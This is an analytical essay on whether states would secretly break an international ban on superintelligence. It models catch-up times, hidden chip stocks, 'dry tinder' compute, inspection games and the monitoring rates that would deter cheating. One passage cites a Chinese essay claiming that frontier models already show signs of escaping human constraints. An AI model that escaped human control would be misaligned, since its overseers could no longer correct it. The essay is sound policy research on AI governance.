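Fear of superintelligence also gives a state little reason to stop exactly at a treaty's limit. Suppose each step past the limit gains the state 1 unit of advantage, x steps create a total catastrophe risk of 0.1% times x², and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. The state's net gain is x − 0.1x², which is largest at five steps, where the risk is 2.5%. If a catastrophe would do 200 units of harm, the gain is largest at two and a half steps, where the risk is about 0.6%. However great the harm, some violation still benefits the state, because a small enough first step adds almost no risk.

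If the risk began right at the limit, at 1.5% for every step, each step would bring a gain of 1 unit and an expected loss of 1.5, so the state would not take even the first. But people who draft bans want a safety margin, so they set the limit well below the point where they expect danger. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded MIRI's proposed training limit in 2025 without causing a catastrophe, so a government that secretly trained a similar model would have good evidence that it would survive. The ceiling in Plan A would eventually be much closer to systems that might be dangerous, so exceeding it would be more frightening, but the resulting model would also be worth more.

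One small violation is unlikely to produce a decisive lead, but it may lead to others. Each step that passes without an accident makes the next look safer, and a better model can help with the research for the next step. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presumes that any prohibited training run aims at superintelligence. This makes a small violation as punishable as a large one, but no more dangerous to the cheat.

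### Would a lone project be more careful?

The model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) can be used to calculate how much more careful a covert defector could be without rivals. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

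Cutting safety by a small amount makes a team likelier to win, but also makes a win more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a cut of size ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is ε times the chance that the team would have won anyway, which is 1/n with n teams. The two balance at

s = µ/(en),

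or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. When µ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster, while one that is 1 point ahead takes every precaution.

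These formulas assume at least two teams, but a single team in the same set-up would finish first whatever its score, so it would gain nothing by cutting safety and would choose s = 1. A covert defector that was sure everyone else was complying would be in the same position. Compliance by others would then make cheating safer as well as more rewarding. A government that values the ban at 0.60 and thinks catastrophe no worse than subjection would accept a risk of up to 40%. It would not start a secret project as hurried as the two-team race, which carries a 50% risk, but it would start a careful one if it estimated the risk at 10%.

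The model assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to work slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because they think nobody is remotely close to knowing how to control a superintelligence. If the best available safety level were 0.3, even an unhurried project would face a 70% risk of disaster. A secret project also has reason to suspect that someone else has broken the ban too, and that suspicion would bring back the pressure to cut corners.

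Secrecy also has drawbacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that hiding research from competitors conflicts with the openness that public scrutiny needs, and a project that hides its existence can hardly invite outside experts to look for its mistakes. Katzke and Futerman expect extreme security, such as cutting computers off from outside networks and watching staff closely, to be expensive and to put off talented people. A secret project would also be short of chips, and using some of them for safety tests would slow training. Suppose a project would take 24 months if it used all its chips for training, and 36 if it set aside a third of them for safety work. If inspectors had a 2% chance of finding it each month, the extra year would raise its chance of being caught from 38% to 52%. The project would therefore have a reason to skimp on safety even without rivals.

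The danger may also shrink while the ban is in force. If the alignment research planned under Plan A succeeded and a cheat could get hold of it, the risk from running a secret project might fall from 50% to 30%, which would no longer deter the government that would accept 40%. The success of the pause would then remove one reason to comply, unless the parties lifted the ban in time.

### What governments appeared to believe in 2026

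In September, Donald Trump rejected warnings of human extinction and put staying ahead of China first, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He then told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology instead of reining it in, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. By 20 November, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he was saying that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to the forum writer jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. A change of tone within ten weeks is a weak basis for a decades-long ban, but it does suggest that a leader's view of the risk can change quickly.

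Chinese officials and party writers have been more willing to name the danger. At the September summit in Washington, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Miailhe told Zhang that China's new AI safety governance framework, issued the same month, lists loss of control among the risks. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published in November in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that AI could come to threaten human survival. The warning is part of a long list that also includes deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. As jacquesthibs notes, the essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

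Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Fear of the technology may not be the reason. Chinese AI companies, in jacquesthibs's impression, take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. A government that shared this view would see little to fear or gain from a secret project, and its restraint might not last if it changed its mind.

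Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the technology as dangerous, but their examples of official action, such as the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, date from 2023 and 2024. Public statements are also weak evidence of what governments believe. A government that planned to cheat would have reason to sound alarmed, because that might persuade others to comply, and one that wanted no limits would have reason to play down the danger.

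Governments that had signed a ban would probably fear the technology more than the governments of 2026 do, or they would not have signed. But the fear that makes a state sign may not be enough to make it comply. Suppose a government values sole control of the technology at 1 and a catastrophe at 0, and puts the risk of catastrophe in an open two-way race at 50%. If it expects to get half of the control when there is no catastrophe, the race is worth 0.25 to it, so it signs a ban that it values at 0.60. If it also thinks that a careful secret project would carry a risk of only 10%, it can expect 0.90 from breaking the ban.

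## How large a lead could a hidden project build while others stand still?

Even a slow project will eventually pass rivals that have stopped, provided nobody finds it first. How soon it passes them and how far ahead it gets depend mainly on how much computing power it can hide and how much it can learn from others. Estimates range from about a year to more than a decade. The shortest is for one country's whole AI programme to overtake a paused leader, and the longest is for a small hidden project to gain a decisive lead.

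### Passing a frontier that has stopped moving

Gan also models how long cheating would take. In his example, two countries pause when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering and the follower is six months behind. The follower then resumes work in secret while the leader waits. It advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so the gains are large at first but shrink as the follower catches up. Near the end, the follower has to rely on its own research, which is only as fast as what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute.

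The follower therefore needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. If its own research closes a fixed amount a of the gap G each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of whatever is left, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

A follower that learned nothing from the leader would need only as long as its lag to catch up, because its own research would already have been keeping pace and would not slow down. Gan's 12 months is an estimate rather than a measurement. He took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and chose the other numbers to fit them.

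In Gan's model, the time a follower needs to catch up falls while both sides comply. Gan assumes that a pause stops research on more capable AI but not the building of data centres, so compute doubles every six months. Research output grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that waits a year before cheating faces the same gap with twice the research capacity.

| Months the cheat needs | Cheating starts at once | After 12 months | After 24 months |
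|---|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, learning mostly from the leader, to pass it | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Follower six months behind with the leader's compute, learning nothing from it, to pass it | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Equal rival, to advance as far as 12 months of full-speed work would have taken it when the pause began | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

Inspectors who could find a secret project within ten months would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though neither side had visibly gained on the other. When the response window is shorter, deterring cheating also requires more monitoring.

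New chips drive this decline. If nobody's compute grew, Gan's formulas would give a catch-up time of about 15 months no matter when the cheating began. A ban that also stopped chip production would keep the response window from shrinking, at least for this reason.

Gan also assumes the follower can run its whole research programme in secret, which is far more than a real cheat could expect to hide. If it ran the programme on 1% of the usual compute, which still doubled every six months, it would pass the leader in about 25 months. Cutting its compute a hundredfold only doubles the time, because most of what it needs to learn already exists in the leading country. Keeping the leader's methods from the follower might therefore slow it more at this stage than taking away its chips.

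Gan acknowledges that a follower can overtake a paused leader without gaining a decisive lead. In his example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the leader after a year. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. At equal capability, the leader's research runs more than seven times as fast as the follower's. By Gan's formulas, the follower would reach that level in about month 48, so it would do so first only if the leader stayed paused for roughly 46 months.

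Even the three-year estimate depends on the secret project doubling its compute every six months. With a fixed stock of chips, it would need about 20 years to get from the frozen frontier to the same milestone. Gan's 12 months is the time needed to gain a temporary lead. That lead matters if a state could use it before its rival restarted. A small project that can't grow would take far longer than 12 months to build a superintelligence.

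### How many chips could a cheat hide?

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed estimates. As Scott Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A*, the group expects that the American and Chinese governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a state using the other 1.5% as aggressively as possible would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and gain a decisive lead.

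AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion under the group's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) and gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. One branch of the scenario follows a smaller project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 in this scenario, and roughly half are used for AI research.

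Out of 200 million chips, the smaller project has 0.25% (500,000) and the median one 0.75% (1.5 million), while Alexander's 1.5% would be 3 million. The estimate of "a decade or more" therefore covers projects that differ up to sixfold in size.

AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research compute tenfold makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. A project with 500,000 chips has 1/200 as many as the 100 million the rest of the world uses for research. If the estimate holds over so wide a range, the project would be about 62 times slower, so a year of work at the frontier would take the project about 62 years, or between 18 and 120 years at the ends of the interval.

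The covert project in the scenario is faster than that, and seems to reach superintelligence around 2044, about 14 years after the deal takes full effect. An open race would have taken only about a year. Some of the covert project's extra speed probably comes from algorithms that reach it from legal research. The group's members had different intuitions while writing the scenario, and they say they remain substantially uncertain.

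Smuggling offers a rough check on the share of chips that can be diverted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that buyers in China obtained between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch estimate that leading chip designers have produced 20 million H100-equivalents in total. The smuggled chips would be about 3% of that (range 1.5% to 8%), which is above the whole range that the AI Futures Project expects a covert project to acquire.

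The comparison is loose because export controls are one country's rules, enforced without the help of the country where the chips end up, and the smuggled chips did not all go to one project. Under Plan A, both governments would trace chips together. But the low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million, more than twice the number of chips in the scenario's covert project. Inspectors starting from records that uncertain would find it hard to rule out such a project.

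### Should permitted AI keep advancing?

A cheat's lead is the gap between its hidden AI and the best AI that everyone else may use, so letting permitted AI improve is one way to limit the lead. This is one argument for Plan A over a full halt. Because a hidden project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre, the plan deliberately slows the improvement of algorithms and gets most of its permitted progress from adding chips.

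In Gan's model, a leader can stay ahead while making surprisingly little progress. At full speed, the leader puts half of its compute into research on more capable AI. If it puts in only 0.86%, the follower never overtakes it, though the gap shrinks almost to nothing. At 0.5%, the follower passes it after about 20 months. The threshold is so low because the follower's own research is so weak. Against a rival with equal compute and skill, the leader would have to match the rival's full pace.

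One of Plan A's authors applied this reasoning to a world that had dismantled its chip industry. In the discussion that followed the scenario's release, he argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would give its owner little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give it more after a halt. In his example, it is 2040 and talks on how to resume AI development safely are going nowhere. The hidden project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient since 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research, with superintelligence likely a few years after that, and nobody else has anything comparable. He did not think the answer was obvious, and he thought dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better.

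However, allowing legal AI to advance can also help a cheat. One that matched Plan A's genius-level systems of the mid-2030s would be much closer to superintelligence than one that had passed a ban set at the level of 2025. Advanced legal models are also worth stealing. AI Futures Project lists two problems it has not solved: how to tell early on whether the parties can prevent theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and how to limit what a hidden project could gain by training on a legal model's answers. After a full halt, there would be no new models to steal or learn from.

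The date of the deal also matters. The plan describes a start one year before AI can automate coding as acceptable, and an earlier one as better. It describes covert projects as much more worrying if the deal begins after that point, when a hidden project could have AI do much of its research from the first day.

### Would dismantling chip production starve the cheat?

Some critics would rather remove the hardware. Under one proposal, the United States, China and their allies would destroy a large part of the existing AI chips, the most advanced factories and the machines needed to equip them. Governments would then have to watch for new factories, which the proposal's proponent thinks is much easier than policing research.

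A supporter of this approach replied to the scenario of the 100,000 hidden chips that chips mostly fail after about five years, and that a cheat in such a world could not buy replacements. If a fifth of the surviving chips failed each year, about 11,000 of the 100,000 chips in 2030 would be left in 2040. The project would then have roughly the effective computing power it started with if algorithms had become ten times more efficient, and about ten times as much if they had become a hundred times more efficient. Failing chips would therefore slow the cheat a great deal but might not stop it.

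He also argued that a superintelligence would be harder to turn into power in a world with few computers and robots. Its owner would have to build robots, factories and weapons almost from nothing, and other states would probably notice and bomb them. Under Plan A, the owner could use the data centres, robots and drones that the deal had allowed. He put the chance that spies would discover the project at more than 70%, and expected that governments that had gone as far as destroying their own chip industry would be willing to attack it. This is one person's judgement, but it suggests that the lead a state needs for dominance depends on the computers, robots and factories available to its AI, which a comparison of hidden and legal AI leaves out.

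A middle course would keep most of Plan A but tightly restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve at whatever pace that allows. A contributor to the scenario favoured this version in the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, and thought it would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the main authors ranked it among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

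### Dry tinder

A growing stock of legal chips makes a hidden project small by comparison, but it also makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Tom Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder". In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that under Plan A the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Using a figure from the AI Futures Project, he assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore run about 25 times as fast if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year would take about two weeks in the first case and about a day in the second.

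The same quantity determines both how slowly the hidden project moves and how fast everyone moves after a collapse. The table applies several values of this quantity to both cases, assuming the rule holds at every scale.

| Effect of ten times more compute on speed | Hidden project with 200 times less compute | After a collapse in 2033 | After a collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times faster (Gan's model) | 14 times slower | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
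| 3.5 times faster | 18 times slower | 12 times faster | 150 times faster |
| 5 times faster (Davidson) | 41 times slower | 25 times faster | 625 times faster |
| 6 times faster | 62 times slower | 36 times faster | 1,300 times faster |
| 8 times faster | 120 times slower | 64 times faster | 4,100 times faster |

The more compute matters, the less dangerous a small hidden project is and the more dangerous a collapse is. A defender of Plan A therefore can't assume that compute matters a lot when dismissing covert projects and that it matters little when dismissing Davidson's worry. The highest estimates of compute's importance are probably too high, since extra chips do little to speed up experiments that have to run one after another.

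If the ban collapsed, the value of a secret head start would also change. Working 62 times slower than the frontier's original speed, a hidden project would get about a sixth of the way to superintelligence in ten years. Its rivals could make the same progress in two months at the original speed. If they restarted with a hundred times more compute, they would need about two and a half days, using Davidson's figure of 25 times that speed. The cheat would have less time to exploit its lead, but the others would have equally little time to notice it and decide what to do.

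*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) replies to Davidson partly by citing "mutually assured compute destruction", the idea that each side could wreck the other's data centres if the deal failed. That threat would have to work within weeks or days. AI Futures Project also says that a version of the plan that limits compute instead of algorithms could address the problem and would be easier to enforce.

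### Which agreement helps the first defector least?

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) offer a way to compare such designs. The guarantees are components built into AI chips that can prove how an owner uses the chips or block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie ask which type of agreement would add least to the first defector's chance of winning the race that follows, and they expect that type to be the most stable.

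Their model gives mutual compliance a value of 1, and gives both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Let W be the value of winning the race, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first defector wins if it does not. Cheating is a mistake when

W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as compliance and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state should comply unless cheating would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as compliance, a 56% chance is enough. An even race would give it a 50% chance, so in the second case a small head start could break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie accept that the result is very sensitive to the value placed on winning. They also note that most states would rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed by AI, and allowing for this makes cheating somewhat more attractive.

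Aarne and Petrie use the criterion to compare two ways of governing chips. In the first, the chips let owners prove how they use them but don't block any use. A state could break such an agreement at any time, but once the others found out, they could abandon it too and catch up quickly. In the second, the chips are locked so that they can't do forbidden work. Cheating is harder, but a state that secretly found a way around the locks could do that work while its rivals' chips were still locked. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the first design is probably more stable, although it looks easier to break.

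By the same reasoning, Plan A's legal data centres protect the parties by letting them respond quickly. Dismantling the chip industry removes that protection. If rebuilding it took five years, a cheat could keep its head start for that long even after being found, unless the others destroyed its project by force. A halt that left the chips intact but idle would fall in between, because permitted AI would not advance but the parties could restart at once.

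The criterion does not settle the choice, because the chips that allow a quick response are also the tinder Davidson describes. Aarne and Petrie call this danger a "compute overhang" and add that it might make cheating less likely, since a more dangerous race is less attractive to start. In their formula, if winning is worth 1.5, even certain victory is not worth having once the chance of catastrophe exceeds one third. The overhang could therefore make an agreement more stable but its collapse more deadly.

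### What if better algorithms matter more than chips?

All the estimates that a hidden project would progress slowly assume that compute is important. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

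At their rated speed, 500,000 H100s could perform that many operations in 56 hours, and 100,000 could do it in 12 days. Real training might take two or three times as long. A hidden project of the size the AI Futures Project has in mind would therefore have ample computing power for the training run itself, if it knew how to train a model like those of 2026.

Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test many ideas, often at scale. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His statement is therefore a stronger argument against limits on single training runs than against limits on a country's total stock of chips. A cheat would need little compute to reproduce methods that others had already worked out, but much more to improve on them.

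The size of the lead depends heavily on how many new methods the rest of the world publishes during the ban. Suppose that published algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After ten years, 500,000 hidden chips could do the work of about 500 million at the start, more than the whole world had in 2029 in the AI Futures Project's scenario. If each halving took five years, they could do the work of only 2 million. Plan A requires research to be public, so progress in algorithms must stay slow to keep the hidden project slow. The AI Futures Project would like to encourage algorithms that work only at very large scale, since these would help only legal projects. It does not know how much limits on large experiments would slow progress on other algorithms, and says the plan may need a different method if they don't slow it enough.

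A sudden breakthrough would invalidate the estimates. When a reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* asked whether the model of covert projects allowed for a rush to a more brain-like design, another replied that large jumps that need far less compute than frontier systems have been rare. He said he would worry more if there were reason to expect the plan to make them more common. Even at 2% a year, the chance of at least one such breakthrough would be 18% over a ten-year ban and 45% over a thirty-year ban.

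Keeping advanced research secret would not necessarily prevent a covert project. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic wanted such research confined to vetted scientists, with American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run a superintelligence without the other knowing. Each would then comply only if it feared the technology enough to leave it alone even if the other might already be using it.

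## How much monitoring makes cheating unprofitable?

A hidden project needs months to pull ahead, and inspectors can use that time to find it. They only need a good enough chance of succeeding that a government would expect to do worse by cheating than by complying.

### The least monitoring that deters

Gan works out that chance in his model of a pause. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, each pays its costs in advance and then decides in secret whether to comply or cheat. When only one country cheats, inspectors discover it at random times, at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance that they find nothing during a response window of w months is e^(−mw). If they miss it, the cheating country gets T. If they find it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get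 R, the payoff of an open race.

Cheating on a complying rival therefore doesn't pay when

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C.

Subtracting R from both sides leaves e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R, and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

In Gan's example, T is 3.2, C is 2.5 and R is 1.0, so the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The follower's response window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so inspectors need to average 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. That gives them only a 32% chance of finding a secret project in time, but it is enough to make cheating unprofitable because a cheat would gain 0.7 if it succeeded and lose 1.5 if it failed.

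The chance of timely detection has to be at least (T − C)/(T − R), where the numerator is the temptation to cheat on a complying rival. A bigger reward for cheating therefore does not always call for more inspection. If T and C both rose by 1, the temptation would still be 0.7, but the required chance would fall from 32% to 22% because a cheater would have more to lose. If T alone doubled to 6.4, the required chance would rise to 72%, and inspectors would need more than three times as many findings a month.

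This deterrence works only on a government that makes roughly the same calculation. A leader who overestimates the prize or ignores the danger may cheat anyway, and would then have a better than even chance of succeeding. To limit the chance of success to 10%, inspectors would need to average 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence.

Nobody knows what rate real inspectors could achieve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how they might count the chips in declared data centres, install cameras to make sure none leave, and check records of what the chips computed, partly by rerunning some of the work. Interviews and whistleblower programmes would help too. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Physical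 inspections could begin at once, but most of the other methods need years of development. These methods would also work better against a state that diverts chips from a declared data centre than against one that hid chips before the ban, for which m depends largely on spies and informants.

### What the parties will pay

Monitoring also makes the agreement less valuable to its members. In Gan's game, each country loses 27 units of value for each finding a month, so at the start it loses 0.86 units at the deterrent rate. A country will join only if C minus the loss from monitoring is at least R, its payoff with no agreement. It will therefore accept at most (C − R)/27, or 0.056, findings a month.

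At first, the deterrent rate is well below that limit. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a cheater would need less time to catch up, and inspectors have to work faster to have the same chance of detecting the cheating in time.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Payoff left from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
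| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The payoff from an open race is 1.0. The two limits meet in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, when so little of the planned 36-month pause would be left that the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to the pause. The agreement would last only until month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of every six, or if the leader needed two months to restart after a finding of cheating.

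The date also depends on how the two countries compare. If the leader expected to win 60% of control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from the pause and be more tempted to break it, so the last date would be month 2.9. If the leader expected only 45%, the last date would be month 25.7. A follower with as much compute as the leader but still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for the agreement to start at all. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of about three and a half months would be long enough, so those two countries could at least begin.

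Gan also suggests a term that would prolong the agreement without faster inspections. The two countries could promise to do equal amounts of safety research as long as both complied, and let inspectors check that too. In his simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a compliant 36-month pause by about a third. The same proportional cut in the game's 10% risk raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Complying is then worth more, so each country is less tempted to cheat and will spend more on monitoring. The last date moves from month 18.9 to 25.5.

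These dates aren't forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration. The price may be small compared with the stakes. Plan A's verification hardware would at first cost less than ten billion dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. If that is right, the cost of the equipment is unlikely to make governments abandon a ban. The more serious drawbacks of inspection are political and military.

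### Would the other country respond?

Monitoring deters cheating only if the other country would act on what inspectors find. By the time they report, the money for monitoring has been spent, and the country that complied must choose between restarting development, with payoff R, and waiting while its rival advances, with payoff S. Its threat to restart is believable only if R is larger than S. In Gan's example, R is 1.0 and S is 0.6. Restarting recovers half of the control over AI, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, but the extra development and danger reduce the payoff by 0.8.

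The difference between R and S measures a state's fear of being left behind, which can push it into racing when it doubts its rival. Here the same fear helps deter cheating, because a state that feels it will certainly respond to a violation.

This protection disappears if an open race is dangerous enough. In the example, racing alone carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and an open race carries 40%. If the risk of an open race were above 53%, R would fall below S, and a country that discovered a cheater would do better to leave it alone than to start a second reckless project. The cheater would then get T whether or not anyone found it, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

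In Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario, an open race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, so the leader's threat to restart is not believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. But compute keeps growing, and by month 10.4 monitoring costs more than the countries will pay. The agreement could therefore sustain itself for only about four months. In a milder version, where an open race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the first day. But avoiding the race is then worth less, and the countries become unwilling to pay for monitoring almost at once.

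A government may also hesitate for reasons unrelated to the danger. Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control. Its paper adds that the United States often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. If there were only an even chance that the other country would respond to a finding, inspectors would have to double their chance of timely detection, from 32% to 64%. That would take 0.084 findings a month, which already costs more at the start of the pause than either country gains from the pause. The agreement would be just as unworkable if a government always responded but took more than about five months.

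### Why inspectors relax

In Gan's model, countries buy a fixed amount of monitoring and receive all of it. Real inspectors have to keep looking year after year, even though they mostly find nothing. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the branch of game theory that studies their incentives to work on arms control in the 1960s.

In a small example, an inspector decides whether to inspect a state, and the state decides whether to cheat. Each entry lists the inspector's payoff first and the state's second.

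| | The state complies | The state cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **The inspector looks** | −1, 0 | −3, −2 |
| **The inspector does not look** | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

An inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and missing a violation lowers it by 10. Catching a violation is still worse for the inspector than compliance, because the rules have failed to prevent the violation.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the state always complies, inspecting is a waste of money, so the inspector stops. The state then does better by cheating, and the inspector has to start again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The inspector inspects a third of the time, so the state's expected gain from cheating is zero, and the state cheats an eighth of the time, so the expected benefit of inspecting equals its cost. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) uses the same argument to prove that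 certain compliance cannot be an equilibrium when an inspector with a limited number of visits can choose whether to make each one.

In this example, the inspector looks only if it thinks there is more than a 12.5% chance that the state is cheating. A long clean record can bring its estimate below that. Suppose it uses Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, which gives 1/(k + 2) after k clean years. After seven years the estimate is 11%, so the inspector stops inspecting. It has mistakenly treated the record as evidence of what the state would do without inspections, when the inspections may have deterred the state from cheating.

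Changing the state's payoffs changes how often the inspector looks, but not how often the state cheats. If the state lost 9 instead of 2 when caught, it would still cheat an eighth of the time, and the inspector would look only a tenth of the time instead of a third. If widespread compliance raised the reward for undetected cheating from 1 to 5, the inspector would have to look 71% of the time, but cheating would be no more common. How often the state cheats depends on what the inspector stands to lose. If the inspector lost 1,000 by missing a violation, as it might if the violation led to a superintelligence, it would keep looking until its estimate of the chance of cheating fell to about 0.1%. By Laplace's rule, that would take almost a thousand years without finding a violation. Inspectors whose governments doubt the danger are therefore the most likely to relax.

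An inspector can solve this problem by committing in advance to a random schedule whose odds the other side can check, as the mathematician Michael Maschler pointed out in 1966, according to von Stengel. In the example, a commitment to inspect very slightly more than a third of the time would make cheating unprofitable on average. The state would comply, and the inspector's expected loss would fall from 1.25 to about 0.33. Gan's monitoring, which both countries pay for in advance, is a commitment of this kind, but it lasts only until the next review, when a government that has seen no violations may question the expense.

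A fixed quota of visits creates a different weakness, because a state that can count the visits can do as it likes for the rest of the year once they are used up. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who can check a set number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Suppose such a state gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. By von Stengel's formula, if the inspector has one visit in twelve months, the state can expect to gain 0.85 from a single well-timed violation. The expected gain falls to 0.55 with three visits and 0.18 with six. To avoid leaving the rest of the year unguarded, an inspector with one visit should make it in the first month with a probability of only 1 in 13.

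Under an AI ban, an inspection that comes too late is little better than none. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models this as an inspection game with a "critical time", the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to meet its aims. The response window plays the same role for an AI ban, but it shrinks as compute grows.

### Does wide participation help?

Wide compliance may make inspectors less attentive, but it also provides more of them. If a single watcher must have a 32% chance of finding a secret project in time, four independent watchers need only a 9% chance each, and nineteen need 2% each. Independence is a strong assumption, because governments that rely on the same satellite pictures or the same informant will tend to miss the same things, and each may leave the work to the others. Wider compliance also means there are more states to watch.

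Adding parties can also make the punishment for cheating worse. In the earlier example, states that race share control over superintelligence equally, and control is worth 1 in total. A state that values the ban at 0.60 has a temptation of 0.40 to cheat when everyone else complies, whether there are two states or five. If its cheating is discovered and sets off an open race, the state gets half of the control with one rival but only a fifth with four. Inspectors therefore need an 80% chance of discovering the cheating in time if there are two states, but only 50% if there are five. Wide participation lowers the required chance because all the other parties are ready to race if the ban fails.

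The result depends on the ban being better than a race, because restarting the race punishes a state only by taking away something it values. If the five states saw the ban as merely freezing the division of power, and valued it at the 0.20 that each could expect from a race, a state caught cheating would be no worse off than if it had complied. Only certain detection would then remove the incentive to cheat.

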